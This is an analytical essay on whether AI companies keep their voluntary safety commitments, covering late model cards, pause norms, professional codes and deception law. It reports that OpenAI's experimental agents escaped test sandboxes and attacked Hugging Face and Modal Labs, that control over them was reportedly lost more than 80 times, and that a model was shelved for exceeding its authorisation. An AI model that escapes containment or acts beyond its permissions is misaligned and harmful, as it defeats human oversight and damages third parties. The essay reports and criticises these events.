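All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 have published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. Publishing one seems to be expected of a serious developer among the Forum's members, but the norm is weak at best across the signatories as a whole. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, complained soon after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short of some part of their promise. Mistral and the other defaulters seem to have suffered little beyond bad marks from watchdog groups.

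### What outsiders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, also graded companies more broadly. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then graded nine companies on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The table shows the average grades beside the two earlier sets of scores. A dash means the assessment did not cover the company.

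| Company | White House commitments kept, on public evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade average, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
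| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | – | No framework | 0.33 |

The rankings largely agree even though each measures something different, which gives some reason to trust the scoring. But all three assessments rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in all of them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that promises a lot.

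Pause commitments are especially hard to check from outside. If a company has never paused, the public cannot tell whether its models never reached a threshold, its safeguards were good enough when they did, its tests were too weak to reveal what a model could do, or it saw the warning signs and carried on. An independent evaluator with access to the company's internal tests might be able to tell, but none of the 12 companies committed in its framework to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

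Companies also use their models internally before release, and seldom say much about it. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal use, and it said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI deserves some credit for answering. Still, readers of a report published on the day of release may think that testing came before use, when staff had already been working with the model for some time.

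### Late safety reports

The clearest breaches have been failures to publish documents, because anyone can see when one is missing. When developers release an important model, they usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, that describes what the model can do, which dangers they tested for and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card.

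Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). In fact, Google published a short card in mid-April and a more detailed one at the end of the month. By then it had opened the model to users of its free app, so access was not limited to a few testers.

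On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that they thought the release set "a dangerous precedent". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, some by the British government's AI Security Institute.

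The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about how they implemented the commitments, but the text set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google therefore had an arguable defence based on the wording. The defence was less convincing in light of the commitment's purpose, since a safety report is most useful to the public when people are deciding whether and how to use the model. Still, the fact that Google defended itself suggests that a norm exists, because it claimed to be following the rule and never suggested that it was free to release models without explaining how it had tested them.

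OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1. In February 2025 it had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card and explained that the model was not a frontier model. This defence also accepted the rule, because it implied that a frontier model would have needed a card.

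xAI went further in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its framework committed it to share evaluation results. The criticism this time came from within the industry. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at xAI* (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that his own company, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices too, but said that they at least tested their models and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

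Barak's and Marks's complaints are what Bicchieri's account predicts when someone breaks a norm, although rivals have an interest in criticizing each other and neither man was speaking officially for his employer. Marks in particular appealed to what other developers did and treated it as the least that xAI should do. Most leading developers publish these reports, competitors notice when one is missing, and the company concerned makes excuses and usually produces the report in the end. The leading American developers therefore seem to have a norm of documenting major releases, though it is vague about timing and the penalty for breaking it is mostly embarrassment.

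### Does the restraint of 2026 show a norm of pausing?

It is much harder to show that the industry has a norm of holding back dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some frameworks now let a company consider its competitors' behaviour when deciding what safeguards to apply, so if one company lowers its standards, others have grounds for lowering theirs.

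In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each wanted other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it could be sure that the others would too.

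In Bicchieri's terms, these companies say they have a conditional preference for pausing but do not expect others to pause. If they are sincere, something close to a norm of pausing may already exist, though nobody follows it. But a company can safely say it would pause if others did when it never expects them to. Only a credible offer by the others to stop would test whether it is sincere.

Meanwhile, some developers have held back, to their real disadvantage, without waiting for such an offer. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked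 the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security.

These decisions count against the view that safety commitments are only for show. A company that cared only about sales would have been tempted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and patch it later. But the decisions are weak evidence of a norm of pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, when another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and frightened customers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, which a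 prudent company might withdraw even if no other developer would.

Anthropic's caution over Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, is harder to explain as a response to incidents. The company withheld Mythos from general release in the spring of 2026, before the public knew of the summer's break-ins, and released a successor with safeguards in June. Yet its decision to withhold Mythos does not seem to have depended on what its competitors would do. A developer that holds back regardless of what others do may be acting on principle or protecting itself, but it is not following a social norm in either case.

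Such decisions could still help to create a norm. Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment suggests that people are more willing to follow a rule when they see others following it, and OpenAI has now set an example for its competitors. There would be evidence of a norm if another developer found the same fault in its own model, released the model anyway, and was criticized by its peers as xAI was over Grok 4. The evidence would be stronger if that developer also felt it had to explain why its case was different.

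### Bad form or a real wrong?

Some of the industry's practices, such as publishing a system card on launch day, are closer to etiquette than others. If a developer has tested a model properly and publishes the card two days late because someone was correcting the charts, it has probably wronged nobody. A reminder and some embarrassment seem about the right response. Whether the document is called a system card or a model card matters even less.

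A late report can, however, be a sign that the company released the model before it finished testing, or that it found something it did not want customers to know. Marks complained about the missing document for Grok 4, but he also doubted that xAI had done the work that the document should have described. Releasing a powerful model without testing it for serious dangers would expose people to an unmeasured risk, even if no company in the industry published system cards.

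The parliamentarians' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro also went beyond custom, because they accused Google of breaking a promise. If Google had promised to report when it deployed a model, as they claimed, then even a harmless delay was more serious than a breach of custom.

Critics judge some conduct to be wrong without checking whether it broke a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children on a large scale and to undress people in photographs.

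## Is AI development a profession, and are safety frameworks its code?

When Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, he judged a competitor by standards he thought everyone in his field should meet. Doctors and engineers also judge their peers by shared standards, but they have professional codes and bodies that can punish those who break them. If AI development were a profession, its code would bind individual developers, whichever company employed them, and a safety framework might be an early version of that code.

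### The marks of a profession

Accounts of the professions based on medicine and law usually include four features: specialised knowledge, control over who may practise, a duty to the public or to clients that comes before profit, and a body that can discipline or expel members.

| Mark of a profession | Medicine | Licensed engineering in the United States | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | A medical degree and supervised training | Usually an engineering degree, examinations and supervised experience | Real expertise, but no required course of study |
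| Control of entry | Nobody may practise without a licence | States license professional engineers, but most engineers work without a licence | Companies hire whom they like |
| Duty to the public | The patient's interests come first | Public safety comes before the employer's wishes | None comes with the job |
| Discipline | A medical board can take away the licence | A state board can take away the licence | An association can expel a member, who can carry on working |

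AI developers have specialised knowledge, but they lack the other three marks. Their knowledge is also less uniform than that of doctors. An AI company may have physicists, mathematicians and software engineers working on the same model, and they did not all learn the same rules of conduct. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, argues that the professional ethics of even two occupations as similar as chemistry and engineering differ in important ways.

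An occupation may still be a profession if its members have no licence. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, point out that most engineers have no licence, yet people commonly regard engineering as a profession. They treat licences and legal privileges as extras that society may grant once a profession exists. On their view, an occupation is a profession if its members cooperate in serving an ideal under shared rules. Davis (1998), in *The profession of engineering*, accordingly requires members to have a certain kind of knowledge and a commitment to use it as the profession's code directs. AI developers could meet both requirements without help from the state.

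### A code as an agreement among practitioners

The philosopher Michael Davis developed this view in a 1991 article, *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which begins on the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. The boosters' O-ring seals had eroded on earlier flights, most severely on the coldest launch, and the company had hardly tested them below 40°F. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with his staff. The Space Center then pressed the company to reconsider, and Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

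To explain what was wrong with Lund's decision, Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what engineering would be like if engineers did not generally put public safety first. An engineer asked to do something profitable but dangerous could refuse only as a matter of personal conscience. Her employer could treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and give the job to someone else, who would face the same pressure. If engineers generally refused such work, the employer would gain little by replacing her. Every engineer therefore has a reason to want all engineers to put public safety first, because this protects each of them from having to choose between job and conscience.

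Employees here face the same assurance problem that AI companies face over pausing. This also explains why Lund could not justify making an exception for himself. He could defend the launch only by citing his own interests or Thiokol's, and a code that allowed such exceptions would protect nobody. By giving way, he let down the engineers whose past refusals had made it possible for him to say no.

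This argument applies even to engineers who never promised anything. Davis, in *Ethics and engineering*, imagines an engineer who denies having promised to follow the code, and gives the profession's answer: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer." AI developers seldom make a comparable claim. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", and no one can tell from that title what rules to expect them to follow.

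The argument also depends on engineers following their code. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if engineers did not generally put safety first, the code would be a dead letter and Lund would have had no professional reason to obey it. On this account, even an excellent code of AI ethics would create no professional duty until developers began to act on it. Byrne (2000), in a review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, says that appraising engineering largely through its codes leads to conflicting results. The codes have certainly conflicted with each other. In 1914 the American civil engineers' code forbade members to take payments from anyone but the client, while the electrical engineers' code allowed it if the client consented. But societies that disagree about such payments can still agree that engineers must protect public safety.

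The Seoul commitments resemble such an agreement between AI companies, since each company could hold back a dangerous model more easily if it trusted the others to do the same. But the frameworks that let a company consider its competitors' behaviour come close to the exception Lund could not have, because competitors cannot rely on a rule that relaxes under competitive pressure. A company can fairly reply that it gains little by keeping a rule nobody else keeps. Davis's point about dead letters supports this reply, but if the reply is right, the companies do not yet have a code.

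### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute warned against taking comfort from this resemblance, arguing that AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles effective: common aims, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and accountability.

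The lack of common aims has changed least. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and the law requires doctors to act in the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The people who build a model, buy it and live with its effects may all want different things. Mittelstadt said that employees' principal duties were to shareholders, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly concludes that market demand rather than a shared moral goal sets the industry's aims. All the leading developers now say they want AI to be safe, but none owes the public the kind of loyalty a doctor owes a patient.

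Some of medicine's professional rules came out of disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules for research on human beings followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 2019 there had been no comparable disaster in AI. That may have begun to change in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". But the incident will become part of a professional history like medicine's only if AI developers draw definite rules from it and teach them to newcomers.

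Methods have changed the most. Mittelstadt complained that each developer had to decide what principles such as fairness and dignity meant in practice. Safety frameworks, with their tests and thresholds, are much closer to the routines of a hospital. But these methods are still unproven. As Stelling and colleagues found, the frameworks often leave the decisive thresholds vague, and a model can pass a test because the test was too easy.

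Accountability has grown too, though more for companies than for individuals. Some legislatures have passed laws about safety frameworks, and California has created a registry for auditors. But individual developers are still not licensed, so they can't lose a licence for skipping steps in a safety test.

### What the computing associations require

Developers can voluntarily accept a professional code by joining either of two large associations, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which covers electrical engineering and computing, or the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing. IEEE's code commits members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly. Every member agrees to the code on joining, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The ACM code makes the public good "the paramount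 consideration" and requires every member to commit to ethical conduct. It also calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems.

"Paramount" means that safety outranks the employer's wishes, but neither code specifies how much danger is too much. Luegenbiehl and Davis show that even defining "the public" is hard. If a danger to the public must threaten everyone about equally, hardly any danger counts. If threatening anyone at all is enough, engineers could never approve an aeroplane or a chemical plant. A useful AI model raises the same difficulty, since almost any such model will help somebody do harm.

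Both associations can punish members. The IEEE bylaws (2022) list censure, loss of a senior grade of membership, suspension and expulsion. Anyone may complain, normally within five years, and expulsion takes a two-thirds vote of the directors present. The ACM's enforcement procedures also allow a letter of admonishment and bans from conferences or publications. Complaints to the ACM must usually arrive within 180 days, and it may decline a case if another organisation has a greater interest or a government is already investigating. A serious dispute about a frontier model could easily fall under that exception.

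Expulsion from a professional association such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) would embarrass a researcher, but it would not stop her from building models. These associations also have no authority over developers who never joined. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a review of earlier research, which found that codes reduce unethical conduct only where organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

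### A code goes with the person

A surgeon who moves to another hospital follows new procedures for booking an operating theatre but keeps the same duties to patients. An AI researcher who leaves Anthropic for xAI no longer has to follow Anthropic's framework, because it set out what the company would do, not what she personally had to do, and she was bound by it as an employee.

Safety frameworks are therefore more like hospital policies than like medical ethics. Medicine needs both, though Mittelstadt observes that doctors seldom apply high-level principles directly, because their institutions' policies already include them. Rewriting a hospital's policy does not release its surgeons from their professional duties. But if an AI company deletes a safeguard from its framework, an employee whose only argument for the safeguard was that the framework required it no longer has grounds to object.

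### The engineer and the missing test

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test every major model before release for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The test takes ten days. A competitor has just announced a launch, and a manager tells the engineer in charge to approve the release today and run the test afterwards.

Her easiest argument is that the manager is asking her to break the framework, which is company policy. She can take the matter to whoever is responsible for the framework, and that may well be enough. But if the directors grant an exception, or amend the framework by its own procedure, the release no longer breaks the policy.

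If she belongs to the IEEE or the ACM, she still has a duty to the public after the amendment. Neither code mentions this test, so she has to judge whether skipping it is dangerous. It may not be if the model is a slightly faster version of one that passed last month, but if the model is far better at biology than its predecessor, the company does not know what it is releasing. The framework is useful evidence here even after the directors have waived it, because it shows what the company thought necessary when no launch was at stake.

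A stricter code would give her more guidance. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers who are overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify their employer "and such other authority as may be appropriate". It also allows them to approve only documents that meet applicable standards. By those rules she should withhold her approval and report the danger. However, AI has few applicable standards except the ones each company writes for itself. Lund had a similar problem, since his use of O-rings was so new that no manual covered it.

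The same code forbids engineers from revealing an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code permits it. She should therefore raise the problem inside the company first, and go to a public authority before a newspaper. She should certainly not sign a form stating that the test took place, because that would be a lie, which is wrong with or without a professional code.

A licensed engineer who approved dangerous work could lose her licence, and so could a colleague who approved it in her place. The AI engineer risks her job if she refuses to approve the release, while a colleague who approves it faces no comparable risk. By Davis's reasoning, a working code would change this. The AI engineer's refusal will delay the launch only if her colleagues would refuse too, or if someone with more power listens to her.

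### Signs of a profession in the making

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI advancement and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

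The statement shows that many developers believe they and their competitors' staff share a responsibility to the public. That is a step towards what Davis means by a profession. But the signatories asked the government to act and did not commit to doing anything themselves, such as refusing to release an untested model. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some presumably feared for their jobs, even though executives had signed too, and others may have had different reasons for withholding their names.

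Another letter came closer to the kind of agreement Davis describes. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms it had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged them to resist the Pentagon's pressure, under the words "We Will Not Be Divided". They were asking their employers not to profit from Anthropic's refusal, much as a professional code asks engineers not to take on dangerous work that a colleague has refused.

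Whistleblower protection makes such refusals less risky. The ACM treats retaliation against members who report violations in good faith as a breach of its code. The IEEE may publicly support engineers whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed its principles, and may intervene in court cases on ethical questions. Neither organization can reinstate a dismissed employee. The law offers firmer protection in some places. For example, a 2025 California statute protects employees of frontier developers who work on the most serious risks and report dangers to the authorities.

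California has gone furthest towards creating a profession, though for auditors of AI models rather than their developers. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 in September 2026, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A companion law covers how outside organisations assess whether AI systems comply with state law. According to CalMatters, the June 2026 version of the registry bill forbade auditors to retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. An auditor that broke the rules could lose its registration and be referred to the state attorney general.

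The registry has two marks of a profession that AI development lacks: some control over entry and a penalty that can damage a livelihood. Supporters compared it with accountancy, where investors rely on auditors they have never met. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill was premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a registry could "breed distrust". This is a good reason to be careful about what registration certifies. The state can verify that an auditor has no financial stake in a company well before anyone agrees on the best test for dangerous capabilities.

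Shared technical standards are further advanced for labelling AI-generated content than for safety testing. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If the signatories of the White House accord agree on a common minimum for testing at their promised meetings, the engineer with the missing test could appeal to a standard her employer has no power to waive.

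### The case against a profession

Licensing would restrict entry to an occupation that has gained much from being open. Able people enter AI research from physics, mathematics and other fields, and some would not bother with a long qualification. Established companies would probably help write the entry requirements and could shape them to suit themselves. Mittelstadt, who favours licensing for high-risk AI, admits that it would be difficult for such a varied group and suggests starting with the developers of particularly risky or public systems. A narrower law could follow engineering, where most practitioners work without a licence, and require one only of those who approve the release of the most powerful models.

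Deciding what an examination for that licence should contain is harder. Medical boards can punish a doctor for ignoring an established treatment, but few methods for testing AI are established, and a new model can make last year's test too easy to be informative. A developer might therefore deserve praise for abandoning an approved test. Until testing methods are better established, a professional body could more fairly enforce duties that do not depend on them, such as reporting results honestly and not concealing known dangers.

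Professional duties could also shift blame from companies to their employees. Large teams build AI models, and Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a fault to one member or decision. He warns that professional ethics can draw attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical business models. For example, a company that set an impossible deadline might blame the engineer who signed the release form.

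The danger is real, but it doesn't mean that individuals should have no duties. Lund was both an engineer and a vice-president, and his boss, Mason, was also an engineer. If only junior staff had professional duties, a code would mostly give the company people to blame. A code that also bound the executives who set deadlines and approve releases would place responsibility on people who can delay a launch.

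## Can a broken safety commitment be punished as deception?

No professional body can discipline AI developers, but US law prohibits them from deceiving consumers. That law can apply to a voluntary commitment even if the commitment itself is not binding.

A developer that ignores its published safety framework may be guilty of deception, even if no law required it to do what the framework says. Deception, in law, is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. For example, no law obliges a café to buy free-range eggs, but if its sign says it uses only those and it switches to cheaper ones, it acts unlawfully by leaving the sign up. It can put matters right by going back to free-range eggs or taking down the sign. The developer is in much the same position. Any offence lies in what it led people to believe, so it can stop offending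 either by following its framework or by no longer saying that it does.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC explained that it must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about buying or using a product.

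The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. It presumes that express claims about a product are material. If a statement has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company can be liable for the false one. This rule could matter for the White House accord of September 2026, whose wording several newspapers reported as stricter than it was. If reasonable customers took "are committed to doing this" as a promise, a signatory would not be protected by its lawyers' reading of the phrase as a report of the company's attitude.

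A company can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested its new model, but does not mention that they had two days to test an earlier version. The announcement is literally true, but most readers would overestimate how much testing took place.

### The precedent of privacy policies

The FTC has used this test on voluntary promises before. In the 1990s no general federal law required American websites to have a privacy policy, but many companies posted one to reassure their users. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing on users' information after saying it would not do so without permission. GeoCities settled, and nearly all of the many similar cases that followed also ended in settlements. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*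 (2014) that companies and their lawyers had come to treat these settlements much like judicial precedents.

In one of them, the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally disclosed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for medication reminders, many of them users of the antidepressant Prozac, by sending them a message in 2001 that showed every recipient's address. The FTC alleged that Eli Lilly's privacy promises implied that it took reasonable precautions, but that it had neither properly trained the employee responsible nor checked his work. By the same reasoning, an accident in an AI laboratory could reveal that the laboratory's claims about its safeguards were misleading.

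The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom, the video-calling company, is an even closer parallel. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening to a call, but the FTC alleged that the company held keys that would have let it listen. Customers had no practical way to check Zoom's claim, just as an AI developer's customers have no practical way to check what it tells them about how it tests its models.

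### What a first offence costs

Zoom paid no fine. When the FTC finds deception, it typically orders the company to stop, and the order may last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception unless the company also broke a more specific rule. For decades the FTC asked courts to make offenders refund their customers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency relied on did not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds another way, but the process is slower and the agency must show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent by the standards of a reasonable person.

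A second offence can be far more expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid nothing. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of breaking that order.

An AI developer might therefore have good reason to fear a case over misdescribed safety tests even if the immediate penalty is small. An order could forbid it to misrepresent its testing and require outside assessments for two decades. It would then have a legal duty, backed by heavy penalties, where it previously had only its own policy.

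### Could the FTC enforce the White House commitments?

After the first White House commitments of 2023, some American lawyers argued that the FTC could hold companies to them as it had held others to their privacy policies. The argument is strongest for the specific commitments. Each company had committed to internal and external security testing of its models before release. A company that skipped the external tests but told customers it honoured the commitments would be making a false statement about its own product. It could not defend itself by saying that the commitments have no enforcement clause, because privacy policies have none either.

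Many of the other commitments would be harder to use in a deception case. The FTC does not generally pursue exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, such as a restaurant's claim to serve the best pizza in the world. A company that calls its approach to AI "responsible" has said little that evidence could disprove. In July 2026 Anthropic described a summary of its safety practices as an account of how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That wording doesn't specify which commitments the company had met, so it would be difficult to prove false. Context can make a vague word more definite, however. "Robust" has no exact meaning, but a claim to have robust monitoring would be false if the monitoring had been switched off.

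A broken promise is also hard to punish as deception if the developer originally meant to keep it. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held that people who lie about their intentions misstate a fact. Directors of a company had raised money by saying they would spend it on improving the business, when they really needed it to pay creditors. But a developer that meant in 2023 to pause at a certain threshold, and dropped the policy in 2026, told the truth about its intentions in 2023.

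The FTC can sometimes punish a broken commitment as deception, because it does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Visitors to a company's website will take a policy posted there as a description of what the company does now. If the company has abandoned the policy but left it online, it is misleading them, even if it was sincere when it published the policy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the company announced the change. Deception law gives developers a reason to withdraw commitments openly, but much less reason to keep them.

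It is also unclear whether safety commitments matter to consumers in the way the test requires. The companies made the Seoul commitments to governments, and few customers read a safety framework before subscribing. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may never ask when its maker would stop training a model that could help build a biological weapon. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records has much more reason to care whether the developer can control its agents, and the FTC can protect organisations that buy products as well as individuals. But the people with most to lose from a dangerous model may not be the developer's customers, and they could suffer great harm without having relied on anything it told them.

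### The federal inquiry of 2026

On 30 September 2026, the day after Trump called the White House accord morally binding, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerned allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it began in the summer. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena.

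The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also asked for some of the companies' marketing materials and, according to a source who spoke to Axios, planned to seek testimony from their top executives. These documents would let the agency compare what the companies told their customers with what their staff knew, as it would want to do if it suspected deception.

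A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The agency might also rely on unfairness rather than deception. A practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that had never published a safety framework could face such a charge.

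### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

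Bonta brings the case partly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI also allegedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) secure enough to keep them from doing damage outside.

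The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the test environment. The state also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Bonta claims that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

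If OpenAI said these things, they are easier to attack as deception than a pause commitment would be. They describe what the company was already doing, so OpenAI could not defend them as honest plans that it later changed. Some are still hard to prove false. The agents' escape does not by itself prove that OpenAI lacked a serious sandbox. But if the company really did not notice for days that hundreds of its agents were attacking someone else's computers, it will have trouble defending the claim that its oversight was constant.

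The state's second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with the rights of a whole community, as when a factory poisons the local water. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so a judge could reject the deception claim and still order changes because of the danger. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

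OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its test environments better.

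Pusateri's reply is mostly about what OpenAI has done since July, which bears on whether the court needs to order anything. It does little to show that the company's earlier assurances were accurate, since they could be false even if competitors have the same problem. But it could support the defence that reasonable people may not have taken the assurances at face value, if everyone who followed AI knew that laboratories struggled to contain their agents. Bonta himself says that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He could answer that the warnings made the assurances more important, because people who know of a danger pay more attention when a company says it is under control.

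The case has only just begun. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta announced it in his newsletter on 22 November. His account of the facts consists of allegations that OpenAI has yet to answer at trial.

### The advocacy groups' suit

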